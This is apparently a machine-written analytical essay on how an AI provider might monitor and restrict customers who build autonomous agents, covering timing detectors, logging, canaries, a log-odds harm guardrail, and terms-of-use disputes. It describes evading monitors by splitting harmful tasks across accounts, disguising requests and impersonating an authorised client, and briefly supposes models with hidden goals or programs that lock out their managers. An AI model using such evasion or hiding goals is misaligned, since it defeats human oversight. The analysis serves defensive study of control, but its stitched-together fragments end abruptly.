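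The researchers had "no reliable way" to group separate API requests from customer scaffolds into sessions, so they could classify a single action but not follow a plan from one action to the next. Claude rated one group of tool calls, autonomous cryptocurrency trades, 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not tell whether anyone had executed the trades. It also couldn't see whether a person reviewed an action later. It believed many apparent data thefts were security tests.

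A provider of a predictor would know even less. The study defined agents by their use of tools and counted tool calls, but a question-only interface produces no tool calls. The researchers also excluded any group of actions that came from too few customers. This exclusion protects privacy but would hide 5 violators among 10,000 customers. In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but these sessions again came from its own product.

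### Can timing reveal a program?

Other researchers have tried to recognise programs by the timing of their actions. One measure is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between actions divided by the average gap. It is zero for a program that acts at exact one-hour intervals, and higher when the gaps are more uneven.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) applies this measure to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent left alone should post on a schedule, while one prompted by a person should post at irregular times. The paper treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and a score above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Among 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.0. The remaining 29.9% were ambiguous.

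*Form Without Function* (2026) draws a different conclusion from irregular timing on the same network. Of the 100 most active agents it examined, 99 had irregular gaps, with scores above 0.7. The paper still treats them as automated because half of each agent's gaps were shorter than four minutes, a pace people don't keep up.

The coffee program shows how regular software can look irregular. It sends three questions within a second, then waits a day, so the gaps between its questions repeat as roughly 0, 0 and 24 hours. Their coefficient of variation is about 1.4, which would count as human prompting on Moltbook. A manager who types one question each morning, at 9:00, 8:00, 9:30, 8:00 and 9:00, scores about 0.05 and would count as a program. If the provider treated the three questions as one event, the program would look regular, but so would the manager. The program could also wait a random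 number of minutes before it starts, which would make its timing less regular.

Websites can also use other clues to detect agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a web browser. Two of the detectors they tested, which were trained to tell humans from ordinary bots, misclassified 39.1% and 34.5% of the agent sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the errors on agents disappeared in all 30 runs.

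That result won't apply to a predictor's records. The detectors recognised agents by the absence of physical mouse movements, because the software controlling the browser clicked without producing them. A question sent through an API involves no mouse, whether a person or an agent sends it. The test data also contained equal numbers of humans, bots and agents, so the result doesn't show how many alarms would be correct where agents are rare.

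Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why such clues may run out. They study AI agents that employees install on company computers without permission. For every agent, they argue, there could be a *behavioural twin*, a program with the same pattern of connections and commands that talks to some ordinary service instead of an AI model. If a detector f uses only behaviour β, and programs a and b are twins, then

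β(a) = β(b), so f(a) = f(b)

If an agent and its harmless twin behave the same way, a detector that looks only at behaviour must either flag both or miss both. In a small test on one workstation, two rules based on behaviour alone flagged all three twins. A detector that also identified the service at the other end of the connection flagged none of the twins and none of the six other harmless programs. It caught each of the 12 test agents in most of its five runs.

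The argument applies to a predictor's provider with the roles reversed. The provider knows that the customer is using an AI model, but it doesn't see what the customer's program does with the answers. Suppose two café chains send the same questions at the same times, and one shows the answers to a manager while the other uses them to place orders automatically. The provider couldn't tell them apart by any analysis of its records. Real customers will rarely match so exactly, and Canale and Soulis accept that agents and ordinary automation may differ in ways that a more sophisticated detector could use. But a customer who wants to avoid detection can try to make its requests resemble those of a customer who only displays the answers.

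Their own detector avoided the problem by running on the user's computer, where it could see both the connection to the model and the commands that followed. That would require access to the customer's machines, and the detector still missed some agents. In 40 scans at random moments, it detected an agent that connected intermittently only 15 times. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds and then stopped.

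### When customers want no records

Detection based on feedback requires the provider to keep its earlier answers, but many customers pay for a promise that it will not. Chan and colleagues describe contracts under which a provider records no inputs or outputs, and others that let the customer delete records after a certain time. Privacy law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adds limits because records of what an agent does may count as personal data. For example, an assistant that books someone's medical appointments leaves a fairly complete record of that person's health.

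Trade secrets raise a similar problem. The laboratory's list of 100,000 molecules may be its most valuable property, and a competitor could learn a lot from it. Volume alarms flag bulk users most often, and these users are likely to be among the customers with the best reasons to refuse logging. If they refuse, the provider may be unable to check whether an alarm was false.

Some monitoring doesn't need stored text. Chan and colleagues distinguish activity logs from *real-time monitoring*, in which software checks each request as it arrives and may block it, without keeping a copy. A rate limit needs only one running count per customer. But real-time monitoring works best for clear rules that the software can apply immediately, and a slow agent may look suspicious only after weeks.

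Short retention periods are therefore least useful against the programs that rate limits don't stop. Chan and colleagues found that Google's no-logging arrangement at the time kept records for 72 hours. A window of that length would include three mornings of coffee orders but at most one decision by a program that plans once a week, so the provider could not check whether one weekly decision followed from the one before.

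As a compromise, the provider could delete the text and keep only the time and length of each message, but these records can still reveal information about customers. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that an eavesdropper who sees only the timing and volume of encrypted traffic can tell different agents' behaviour apart. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) calculates 176 statistics from encrypted traffic and finds that such patterns can reveal which model someone is using and what category of question they asked. Both papers treat these leaks as a privacy risk, but a provider could use the same patterns to look for agents. A customer who demanded that the provider keep nothing would have reason to object to these records too.

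Limiting access may be easier than choosing what to delete. Chan and colleagues propose that an outside body get no more detail than its purpose requires. An inspector might receive totals for all customers, records without names for some, and a named customer's records only after showing a compelling need. The paper cites the US derivatives regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size. A size threshold makes sense there because large trades can move prices, but a predictor's most worrying customer might send very few questions.

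Deleting records also makes it harder to find hidden goals. If the provider keeps its forecasts, it can compare them with what happened and look for errors on one subject that all lean the same way. Without customers' records, it could still make this comparison using its own questions, but it might not think to ask about the subject where the forecasts are biased.

### Linking an action to an account

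The wholesaler knows that an order arrived, and the predictor's provider knows that somebody asked about it. An *agent identifier* could link the order to the question. Chan and colleagues use the term for a label attached to an agent's outputs that shows that an AI agent is involved, and perhaps which one. In a request from one program to another, the identifier could be a short line at the top. It could point to an *agent card* that lists the agent's goal, permissions, tools and underlying model, and the people responsible for it.

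The provider of a predictor can't attach such a label to the final action. The predictor returns a number, such as 0.83, and the label would be lost when the customer's code turned that number into an order. Instead, the customer's program would have to put the same identifier on both its questions and its orders. If something went wrong, the wholesaler could report the identifier, and the provider could look up the account.

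Honest customers might give their agents identifiers voluntarily, and Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could refuse requests from agents without one. A bank might require an identifier before moving money. Choudhary and colleagues note that Cloudflare, which protects websites, already has a protocol called Signed Agents that lets agents prove their identity cryptographically. But an agent can pretend to be a person using the ordinary website. Chan and colleagues also warn that requiring identifiers could give a few large companies power over who may use agents, and they call for more research before identifiers are made mandatory.

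Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace a harmful agent to an account without requiring agents to identify themselves in advance. After someone reports the agent, an authorised investigator plants a distinctive detail, called a *canary*, where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference code in a reply to a customer-service message. If the agent passes the canary to its model, the company hosting the model can search its records from that moment and find the account. The search starts from a known incident, so it avoids much of the base-rate problem.

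A malicious customer could rewrite incoming text to remove odd codes, so the researchers plant several ordinary features that the agent needs for its task, such as a caller's mood and topic, and look for the combination. If each of five features appeared independently in 10% of conversations, only one conversation in 100,000 would contain all five. The customer can remove the features, but then the agent loses information it needs.

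This method should work less well for a predictor. A language model that runs a telephone scam has to read what the victim said, whereas the coffee program's question to the predictor contains little more than a wholesaler, a weight and a date. An investigator who planted an unusual product code in a delivery notice would find it in the provider's records only if the program copied that notice into a question and the provider kept the question, which a no-logging contract would forbid.

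## Screening answers one at a time

The guardrail in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues screens each answer before the customer receives it, whereas usage records and canaries help the provider only afterward. The Predictor estimates the answer's risk, and the provider's scaffold decides whether to release it.

Suppose the designers define the harm H as a deliberate blackout that lasts more than a day. A customer asks whether the regional grid would stay up if two particular substations failed together. A grid engineer needs the answer for planning, but a saboteur could use it too. The guardrail estimates the probability of H if the customer gets the answer and if they don't, and compares the two.

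### Log-odds and the threshold α

The comparison uses *log-odds*. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one in a million has log-odds of about −13.8. Adding 0.01 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.01, however likely the event was. This suits rare harms, because under a rule that instead let each answer add 0.1 percentage points to the probability, a single answer could make a one-in-a-million harm about a thousand times as likely.

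For each answer q, the guardrail calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold q))

where Q is the Predictor's probability and c is the context that the scaffold supplies. If releasing the answer would lower the risk, Δ counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer when Δ reaches a threshold α.

Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of a blackout at 1 in a million if the customer gets no answer and 1.2 in a million if the customer gets one. Then Δ is ln(1.2), or about 0.18, and a guardrail with α = 0.01 withholds the answer. A forecast about coffee deliveries doesn't change the chance of a blackout, so the guardrail allows it.

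α applies to one answer at a time. A separate limit, A_safe, applies to the whole deployment. It caps how much all the released answers together may raise the log-odds of H, compared with a system that never answers anything. Bengio and colleagues leave both numbers to the designers and describe A_safe as a normative choice, since somebody has to decide how much added risk is acceptable.

The two limits also differ in whether an inspector can check them. The scaffold calculates Δ from the Predictor's own estimates, so an inspector with the records and the model could repeat the calculation. The definition of A_safe uses the ideal Bayesian posterior, which nobody can compute exactly.

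### Many small rises

A guardrail that applies α correctly to every answer can still let the deployment exceed A_safe. Bengio and colleagues note that many releases that are acceptable one by one could combine into a larger effect, so their safety argument needs the extra assumption that the guarded system would stay within A_safe even if its Predictor matched the ideal posterior perfectly. The per-answer rule doesn't guarantee this, so the problem can arise even with a completely honest Predictor. It matters most for goals that customers supply.

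With α at 0.01, the guardrail releases only answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by less than 0.01. In a worst case where these rises add up, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by at most 10. The log-odds of a one-in-a-million harm could then rise from −13.8 to about −3.8, a probability of about 2%.

| Probability of the harm at the start | After a rise of 0.01 | After a rise of 0.5 | After a rise of 10 |
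|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.01 in a million | 1.65 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.01 in 1,000 | 1.65 in 1,000 | 95.7% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 62.2% | More than 99.99% |

Real use should fall far short of this, because most questions have nothing to do with H. But a program with a goal connected to H might ask many related questions, and the answers could all push in the same direction.

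Suppose the designers want to limit the total rise to 0.5. Spread evenly over 1,000 answers, that allows 0.0005 per answer. The guardrail would then withhold many useful answers, including any that made a blackout even 0.05% more likely. It would also have to distinguish a risk of 1.0000 in a million from one of 1.0005 in a million. Unless the Predictor's errors in the two estimates nearly cancel, they could easily exceed that difference, and the guardrail would start to withhold harmless answers more or less at random.

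A_safe covers everything the system releases to all its customers. If 10,000 customers each send three questions a day, the provider releases about 11 million answers a year. Dividing 0.5 equally among those answers gives an α of about 0.00000005.

An *online risk budget* would waste less. The scaffold starts with the full 0.5, subtracts the Δ of each answer it releases, and stops releasing risky answers when the budget runs out. If 990 answers each have a Δ of 0.00001 and ten have a Δ of 0.04, the total is about 0.41, so it can release all 1,000. The equal division would have blocked the ten. However, customers who ask early can use up the budget for everyone else, and a hostile customer might do this on purpose.

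Bengio and colleagues mention both a fixed threshold for each release and an online budget, but only for a deployment of limited length. Both also depend on knowing how the rises for single answers relate to the total, which they haven't established. They leave other options to future work, such as starting a new budget for each episode of use or changing α over time. A new budget for each episode would suit a service that runs for years, but a patient customer could wait for the next one.

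The rises in risk would add up to the total rise if each check treated all earlier releases as given and all later answers as withheld. Each answer would then start from the risk left by the previous one, as long as nothing else changed in between. The formula in the 2026 paper instead leaves the rule for all other questions unchanged, so later answers may still go out. The check can also take earlier releases as given only if it has information about them.

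### What the guardrail has to remember

The context c typically includes the background to the current question and may include a history of past queries. Without that history, the guardrail can miss a danger completely.

Suppose a saboteur needs two facts: which substations to attack, and on which night the repair crews will be short-staffed. With one fact or neither, the chance of a blackout is one in a million. With both, it is one in a thousand. If the guardrail assesses each question without the customer's history, it finds that neither answer raises the risk and releases both, though together they raise the log-odds of a blackout by 6.9. Keeping a running total wouldn't help, because the measured increase for each answer is zero. If c includes the history, the guardrail can detect that the second answer completes the pair, and withholds it.

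Without the history, a good Predictor would allow for the possibility that the customer already has the other fact. If this is true of one in 1,000 people who ask about the repair crews, answering one of them roughly doubles the average risk. That is a rise of 0.69 in the natural log of the risk, so the guardrail refuses. It has to refuse all 1,000 because it can't tell which of them is dangerous. A provider can therefore be cautious without a history, but it will turn away honest customers.

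The provider may also see only some of a customer's questions. The saboteur could ask about the substations from one account and the crews from another, or get one of the facts from a different provider. If a contract forbids logging, the guardrail can't take earlier questions into account. In each case, the provider can't assess the combined effect of the answers, however carefully it checks the ones it sees.

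A stateless Predictor can still meet this need for history, because the scaffold can keep the records and add them to each query. But after a few thousand questions, the scaffold would have to select or summarize the records to fit the Predictor's maximum input length, and it might drop an earlier answer that mattered.

Supplying the history also weakens the protection that statelessness gives against hidden goals, because the Predictor could use its earlier answers to keep its false ones consistent. The provider could have a separately trained model check the history, or keep the history out of ordinary queries and use it only for estimates of harm. The second option still gives the Predictor the history when it estimates harm, which is when a false answer of "safe" would do the most damage. A provider that wants to catch customers who split up a harmful task may have to accept some of this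 risk.

### Tests on sequences of requests

Researchers who work on ordinary language models have run into the same problem. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) criticizes safety research for testing single exchanges and failing to model how risk compounds over a conversation. *TRACE* (2026) shows with a standard inequality how small risks can accumulate:

P(at least one unsafe answer in T) ≤ P(answer 1 is unsafe) + … + P(answer T is unsafe)

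If each of 1,000 answers has a one-in-10,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe could be as high as 10%. This limit holds whether or not the errors are independent. No one has shown the same for the sum of the guardrail's rises. But the limit only counts answers that are unsafe in themselves, so it doesn't cover the saboteur's two facts, each of which is harmless alone.

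*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well AI monitors notice a harmful task that a user has split into innocent-looking requests. Each monitor could wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96% of the harmful tasks, compared with 78% for one that read only the current message.

The monitors were much worse at judging *when* a conversation became harmful. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The monitor that caught 96% timed its flag well in only 17% of cases. Monitors told to judge the agent's actions did better, at 33% to 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparations that caused no harm. A guardrail that flagged this early would withhold many answers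 before there was any harm to prevent.

One monitor read only what users and tools had sent to the agent, which is closer to what a predictor's provider would see. It caught 94% of the split-up tasks, but only 14% of its first flags were well timed. It also saw the results of the agent's actions, which a provider with a question-only interface wouldn't. A language model wrote the conversations, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well the monitors would work against someone trying to evade them.

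In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate evasion, in which an attacker spreads a hacking task over many accounts. They call monitors that read one conversation at a time "structurally blind" to misuse that is visible only when conversations are viewed together. Their monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model read a group together once it contains enough mildly suspicious material.

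In simulated traffic with 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks, while the best ordinary monitor caught 55%. Both falsely flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations. The advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and attacks are probably rarer in real traffic than in this test. Brown and colleagues conclude that pooling evidence helps but doesn't solve the problem.

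In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions, which it could do only because it had records of those sessions.

These monitors judge whether text looks suspicious, while the 2026 guardrail would estimate how likely a harm is. A Scientist AI that worked as intended might do considerably better than a monitor built on a small language model, but it would still need access to the earlier questions.

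### Screening for harm and screening for agency

The guardrail measures harm, and its formula doesn't include agency. Even a perfect guardrail would let the coffee program run for years, because no delivery forecast makes a blackout more likely. It would also block an answer about the substations to a lone saboteur who has no program and asks only once.

One can argue that harm is a better thing to measure than agency. People want to restrict agents because agents might do harm, and a program that only orders coffee doesn't need restricting. A rule about agency would also miss the saboteur, who might do more damage with one good answer than the café chain could do with a million. *AI Safety* takes roughly this view. Its design uses the Predictor to make an agent safer rather than to establish that no agent exists, so actions an agentic scaffold proposes can go ahead if they are within the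 safety thresholds.

The argument depends on the designers choosing the right H. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They say H needn't be perfect for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. But a customer's planner applies this pressure when it searches for whatever achieves its goal and ignores the side effects. One harm Bengio and colleagues suggest is the system escaping human oversight. A coffee program that locks out its managers does this on a small scale, but a definition written for the provider's system wouldn't cover it.

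Supporters of a ban on long-term planning agents have another reason to care about agency itself. Cohen and colleagues expect such agents to hide their danger from tests, so a low estimate of harm would be poor evidence of safety. This worry is weaker when the customer's planner is ordinary code and an honest Predictor makes the estimate, but it applies in full if the customer has put another capable AI in the loop.

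The guardrail can miss an agentic program even if the designers make agency itself the harm. H can be any event that people can describe clearly, so the designers might choose "this customer runs a program that pursues a goal without supervision". The guardrail measures only the difference that one answer makes. The café chain will run its program tomorrow whether or not it gets today's forecast, so Δ is close to zero and the answer passes.

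A narrower definition, such as "a program acts on this answer without a person checking it", has the opposite fault. That event cannot happen if the guardrail withholds the answer, and if the guardrail releases it, the event is as likely as the customer is to be running such a program. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so Bengio and colleagues replace very small probabilities with a fixed minimum. If the minimum is one in a million and the provider thinks that one customer in ten runs such a program, Δ is 11.6 for every customer, and the guardrail refuses them all.

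If the exemption required predictors to withhold answers that make certain harms more likely, an inspector could recalculate Δ for a sample of released answers in the guardrail's records and see whether the provider had applied its own rule. The records wouldn't help if the exemption required that nobody use the predictor as part of an agent, because a manager and a program that send the same question in the same context get the same Δ.

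## Terms of use and customer vetting

A provider that can't see how customers use its answers can still make them promise not to build agents, and can check who they are. Each control depends on the other, because the provider can't sue or permanently ban a customer it can't identify, and can't claim a breach by a customer who never made the promise. Both controls address goals that customers supply, not hidden goals in the model.

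### A no-agent clause

In plain words, the clause might read:

> The customer may not let a program keep taking actions it chose using the predictor's answers unless a person approves each action before it takes effect.

An *action* is anything that changes something outside the program and its own records, such as an order, a payment or a message. To *approve* an action, a person must see it and agree to it before the program takes it. The words "keep carrying out" limit the clause to programs that act repeatedly, so it does not cover a saboteur who asks one question about a power grid.

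The clause allows an analyst at an insurance company to ask 40 questions a day about storms, read every answer and write a report. She may also have a script send 500 questions overnight and print the answers in a table, because the clause covers what happens to the answers, not who types the questions. She may even follow the forecasts every time without using her own judgment.

A bank is harder to classify. Its program scores 10,000 payments a day for fraud and flags the 200 most suspicious for an investigator to decide on. But if the program releases the other 9,800 itself, or freezes the flagged payments until the investigator gets to them, it is acting without approval. The clause would forbid both unless the provider added exceptions. The investigator's workload matters too. In an eight-hour day he has 2.4 minutes for each of 200 cases, but if the bank lowers its threshold and the program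 flags 2,000, he has about 14 seconds for each. He would still be approving each action in the sense of the clause, but probably without thinking about it.

The third customer, the café chain, has changed its coffee program to send a manager the planned orders at 6:00 and place them at 6:30 unless she objects. The clause forbids this because the program treats silence as consent, so the orders go out even if the manager is asleep. A weaker clause requiring only that a person be able to stop the program would allow it.

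| Customer | A person must approve each action | A person must be able to stop the program |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst reads every answer | Allowed | Allowed |
| The bank's program flags cases for a person | Allowed for cases it only flags; forbidden where it releases or freezes payments itself | Allowed if someone can stop it |
| The café chain's program acts unless a person objects | Forbidden | Allowed |

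Real terms of use contain versions of both requirements. Anthropic's new usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) mentions clearer requirements for high-risk uses and new controls for Claude models that take physical actions autonomously. For high-risk advice, the customer needs a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. For autonomous physical actions, a qualified person must watch and stop them if necessary, which is closer to the weaker clause. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* lists eleven high-risk areas, which include medical advice, credit and employment rather than everyday tasks like ordering coffee.

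These terms do not ban agents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies additional guidelines to "agentic use", as it does to chatbots and products for children. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* describes an earlier revision that clarified how customers may use agents.

### What a promise lets the provider check

A customer who signs a clause against building agents may still break it, but the clause gives the provider grounds to act if it learns of a breach. It may also stop an honest customer who would otherwise have built an agent without thinking about it.

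The contract can also require the customer to answer questions. Anthropic's terms for school customers require them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. A predictor's provider could write the same duty into every contract and ask for specific evidence, such as a log with the time of each proposed action and each approval. If the café chain's log showed 200 approvals in one second, nobody had read the proposed actions before approving them. A customer could forge the log, but some customers who would neglect to mention a program would not go as far as forging evidence.

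The provider also has to decide whom a no-agent clause binds. Anthropic's policy covers both its direct customers and the end users of products that integrate Claude. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a company running a chatbot on Claude may be exposed to its users' behaviour and should consider whether its terms deal with that. Customers would need to pass on a no-agent clause in the same way. Otherwise, a customer could comply with the clause and still sell the model's answers to someone who had not agreed to it.

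### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

Providers have policed their customers' software for years, but none of the cases below tested a rule against building agents. The disputes were about content, price, competition or trust in a new owner.

OpenAI's review of applications built on its GPT-3 language model is the oldest case and the closest to an inspection. When OpenAI opened the model to outside developers in June 2020, it kept a waiting list and required developers to get its approval before releasing an application to the public. This let OpenAI ask what a product was for before anyone used it. By March 2021, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers.

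OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, crediting progress on safety that included models that followed instructions better and a filter for harmful content. It then loosened the review in stages. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. The growing number of developers was probably another reason for loosening the review, since someone had to read each application. The change also meant that OpenAI checked customers' traffic instead of their designs, and a provider has trouble recognizing an agent from traffic.

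Project December shows how the earlier system dealt with a product that OpenAI disliked. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, ran the site, where people could talk to GPT-3 chatbots and create their own. In July 2021 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported on a man who had used it to simulate his dead fiancée. Traffic surged, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for a larger usage allowance. According to The Register's report that September, OpenAI then asked him to stop users from customizing bots, add a content filter and monitor conversations. He refused, and OpenAI ended his access. He kept the site running with other language models.

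The newspaper story and Rohrer's own request drew attention to the site, so the case is weak evidence of what a review can discover when a developer keeps quiet. The sanction removed one model from the product, which continued without it.

### Anthropic and outside agent programs

In 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with customers who were running agents. Its consumer subscriptions have a flat monthly price, while its API is priced by the amount of text. Programs such as OpenCode and OpenClaw signed in with a person's subscription and ran Claude in a loop, sometimes all night. One developer quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* estimated that a month of heavy use could cost over $1,000 through the API, compared with $200 for the most expensive subscription.

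OpenCode had gained access by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, Anthropic's own program. Early in the year Anthropic tightened its checks against this, and the outside tools stopped working. Anthropic said unauthorized programs caused bugs and usage patterns that it couldn't diagnose. Its filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and it said it was reversing the bans. OpenCode's developers responded with a $200 plan that reportedly sent its traffic through a business API instead.

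Anthropic introduced the written rule after the technical one. It revised its terms in mid-February to restrict subscription logins to its own products, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report gives an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw. Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* adds that developers needed Anthropic's approval before offering a Claude login in their own products, a limited version of the kind of permission requirement OpenAI had dropped.

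On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their normal allowance for outside programs. Subscribers could still use such programs with their accounts if they paid separately, according to the company's notice, which a customer posted on Hacker News (*Tell HN*). The Indian Express' *Anthropic pauses token-based pricing for Claude Agent SDK* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

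In May Anthropic brought outside agent tools back to paid plans but put them on a separate credit meter, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The plan, due to start on 15 June, separated use by programs from use by people. Tech Times' *Anthropic Ends Subscription Subsidy for Agents June 15* (2026) lists what counted as use by programs: Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a command for running Claude Code from scripts, an integration with the code-hosting site GitHub, and outside applications that used the toolkit. Chat and interactive use of Claude Code stayed on the ordinary allowance.

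This rule sorts uses by the software that sends the request, so it only loosely resembles a no-agent rule. A laboratory's script that only scored molecules would have counted as a program. Claude Code, which can work for most of an hour between human inputs, would have counted as a person's use if someone had started it by typing. A provider could apply such a rule quite reliably, but it would wrongly restrict some of the analyst's work and still permit some agents.

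Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) notes that people had been able to run OpenClaw since April through Claude Code's scripting command. Customers could therefore still run outside agents on a flat subscription after months of blocks, bans and new terms.

Google seems to have had a similar dispute. In a thread on its developer forum, *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, subscribers complain that Google locked them out without warning for using outside agent programs, and one asks for rate limits instead of bans. These are only customers' accounts.

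### Bans for deception and competition

Anthropic has acted against an automated program because of the content it produced. Search Engine Journal describes a network of about 70 websites, run by a French advertising agency, that posed as independent local news outlets. The network used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for automatic publication. Anthropic removed the account and banned the organization behind it for the deception. A person posting the same articles by hand would have broken the same rule.

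Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid customers to use its service to build a competing product. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in August 2025, and that staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later lost access to Claude. They had been using it through Cursor, a programming tool made by another firm. Cursor was an integrator, so the account belonged to a legitimate customer even though the users worked for a company that Anthropic would have refused.

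### OpenAI and Cursor

The most prominent dispute of 2026 also involved Cursor. In June, SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, agreed to buy the startup that makes Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and it completed the purchase in August (Shah and Kalia, 2026). On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI usually gives large partners custom contracts to ensure they follow its terms. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI cited the conduct of other companies Musk had owned, without accusing Cursor of breaking any rule. It said Twitter had broken a contract after he bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI concluded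 that it couldn't be confident about the new owner, and said that Cursor would get no future models in the meantime.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the 12 November cut-off without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds its most capable model, Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic complains that almost nothing is known about the protections either.

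OpenAI's reasons may be good ones. It credits technical progress by both companies, and threatening to end a contract is an ordinary way to get better terms. But an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI learned something about SpaceX's conduct between August and December or just wanted to keep the customer.

Even if OpenAI had stopped supplying the integrator as originally planned, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside the tool by entering their own API keys (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI would still have answered questions sent through the integrator's software.

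### Checking who the customer is

The simplest form of vetting is an identity check. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organizations that wanted API access to its most advanced models. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. To verify an organization, a representative presents a government identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organization every 90 days. The check ties an account to a person, but it doesn't examine what the organization builds.

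*Ownership and location rules* exclude customers because of who controls them or where they are. Anthropic had long refused to serve some countries, including China, and in September 2025 it extended this to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those places, wherever the companies operate. Indirect ownership can be assessed in two ways. Suppose a firm in an excluded country owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a customer in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives 36%, which is under the limit. But the firm controls the holding company, which controls the customer, so a provider that followed the chain of control would refuse. Both methods depend on ownership records that the customer supplies or that a public register happens to hold.

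A government can impose stricter rules. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, the United States ordered Anthropic to shut off access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who wasn't a US citizen. To obey such an order, a provider has to check citizenship, which a billing address doesn't reveal.

*Trusted access* programs give vetted customers more access than others get. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 because a request to find flaws in software may come from someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to break in. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. All still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies. Anthropic has comparable programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to ConductAtlas,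 a site that publishes machine-written summaries of companies' terms.

A predictor's provider could use tiers in the same way, reserving large allowances and explanations for vetted customers such as the laboratory with its list of molecules. But a customer who passed the vetting and then built an agent would have a better predictor to build it with.

### Why identity matters to the promise

A customer who is tempted to break the no-agent clause has something to gain and something to lose. Let g be the monthly gain from the forbidden program, p the chance each month that the provider notices, and L the cost to the customer of being cut off. On money alone, breaking the promise pays when

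g > p × L

Suppose automatic ordering saves the café chain $500 a month, the provider has a 2% chance each month of noticing, and losing the predictor for good would cost the chain $40,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $40,000 = $800 a month, so the chain is better off keeping its promise. If it could open a new account under another name at a cost of $200, the expected loss would fall to $4 a month, and the chain would be better off breaking its promise.

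Identity checks increase L by making bans last. They do less when another provider sells something similar, because L is then only what the customer loses by switching, as it was for Project December. p stays small even with identity checks, because they don't make the customer's program any easier for the provider to see.

### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

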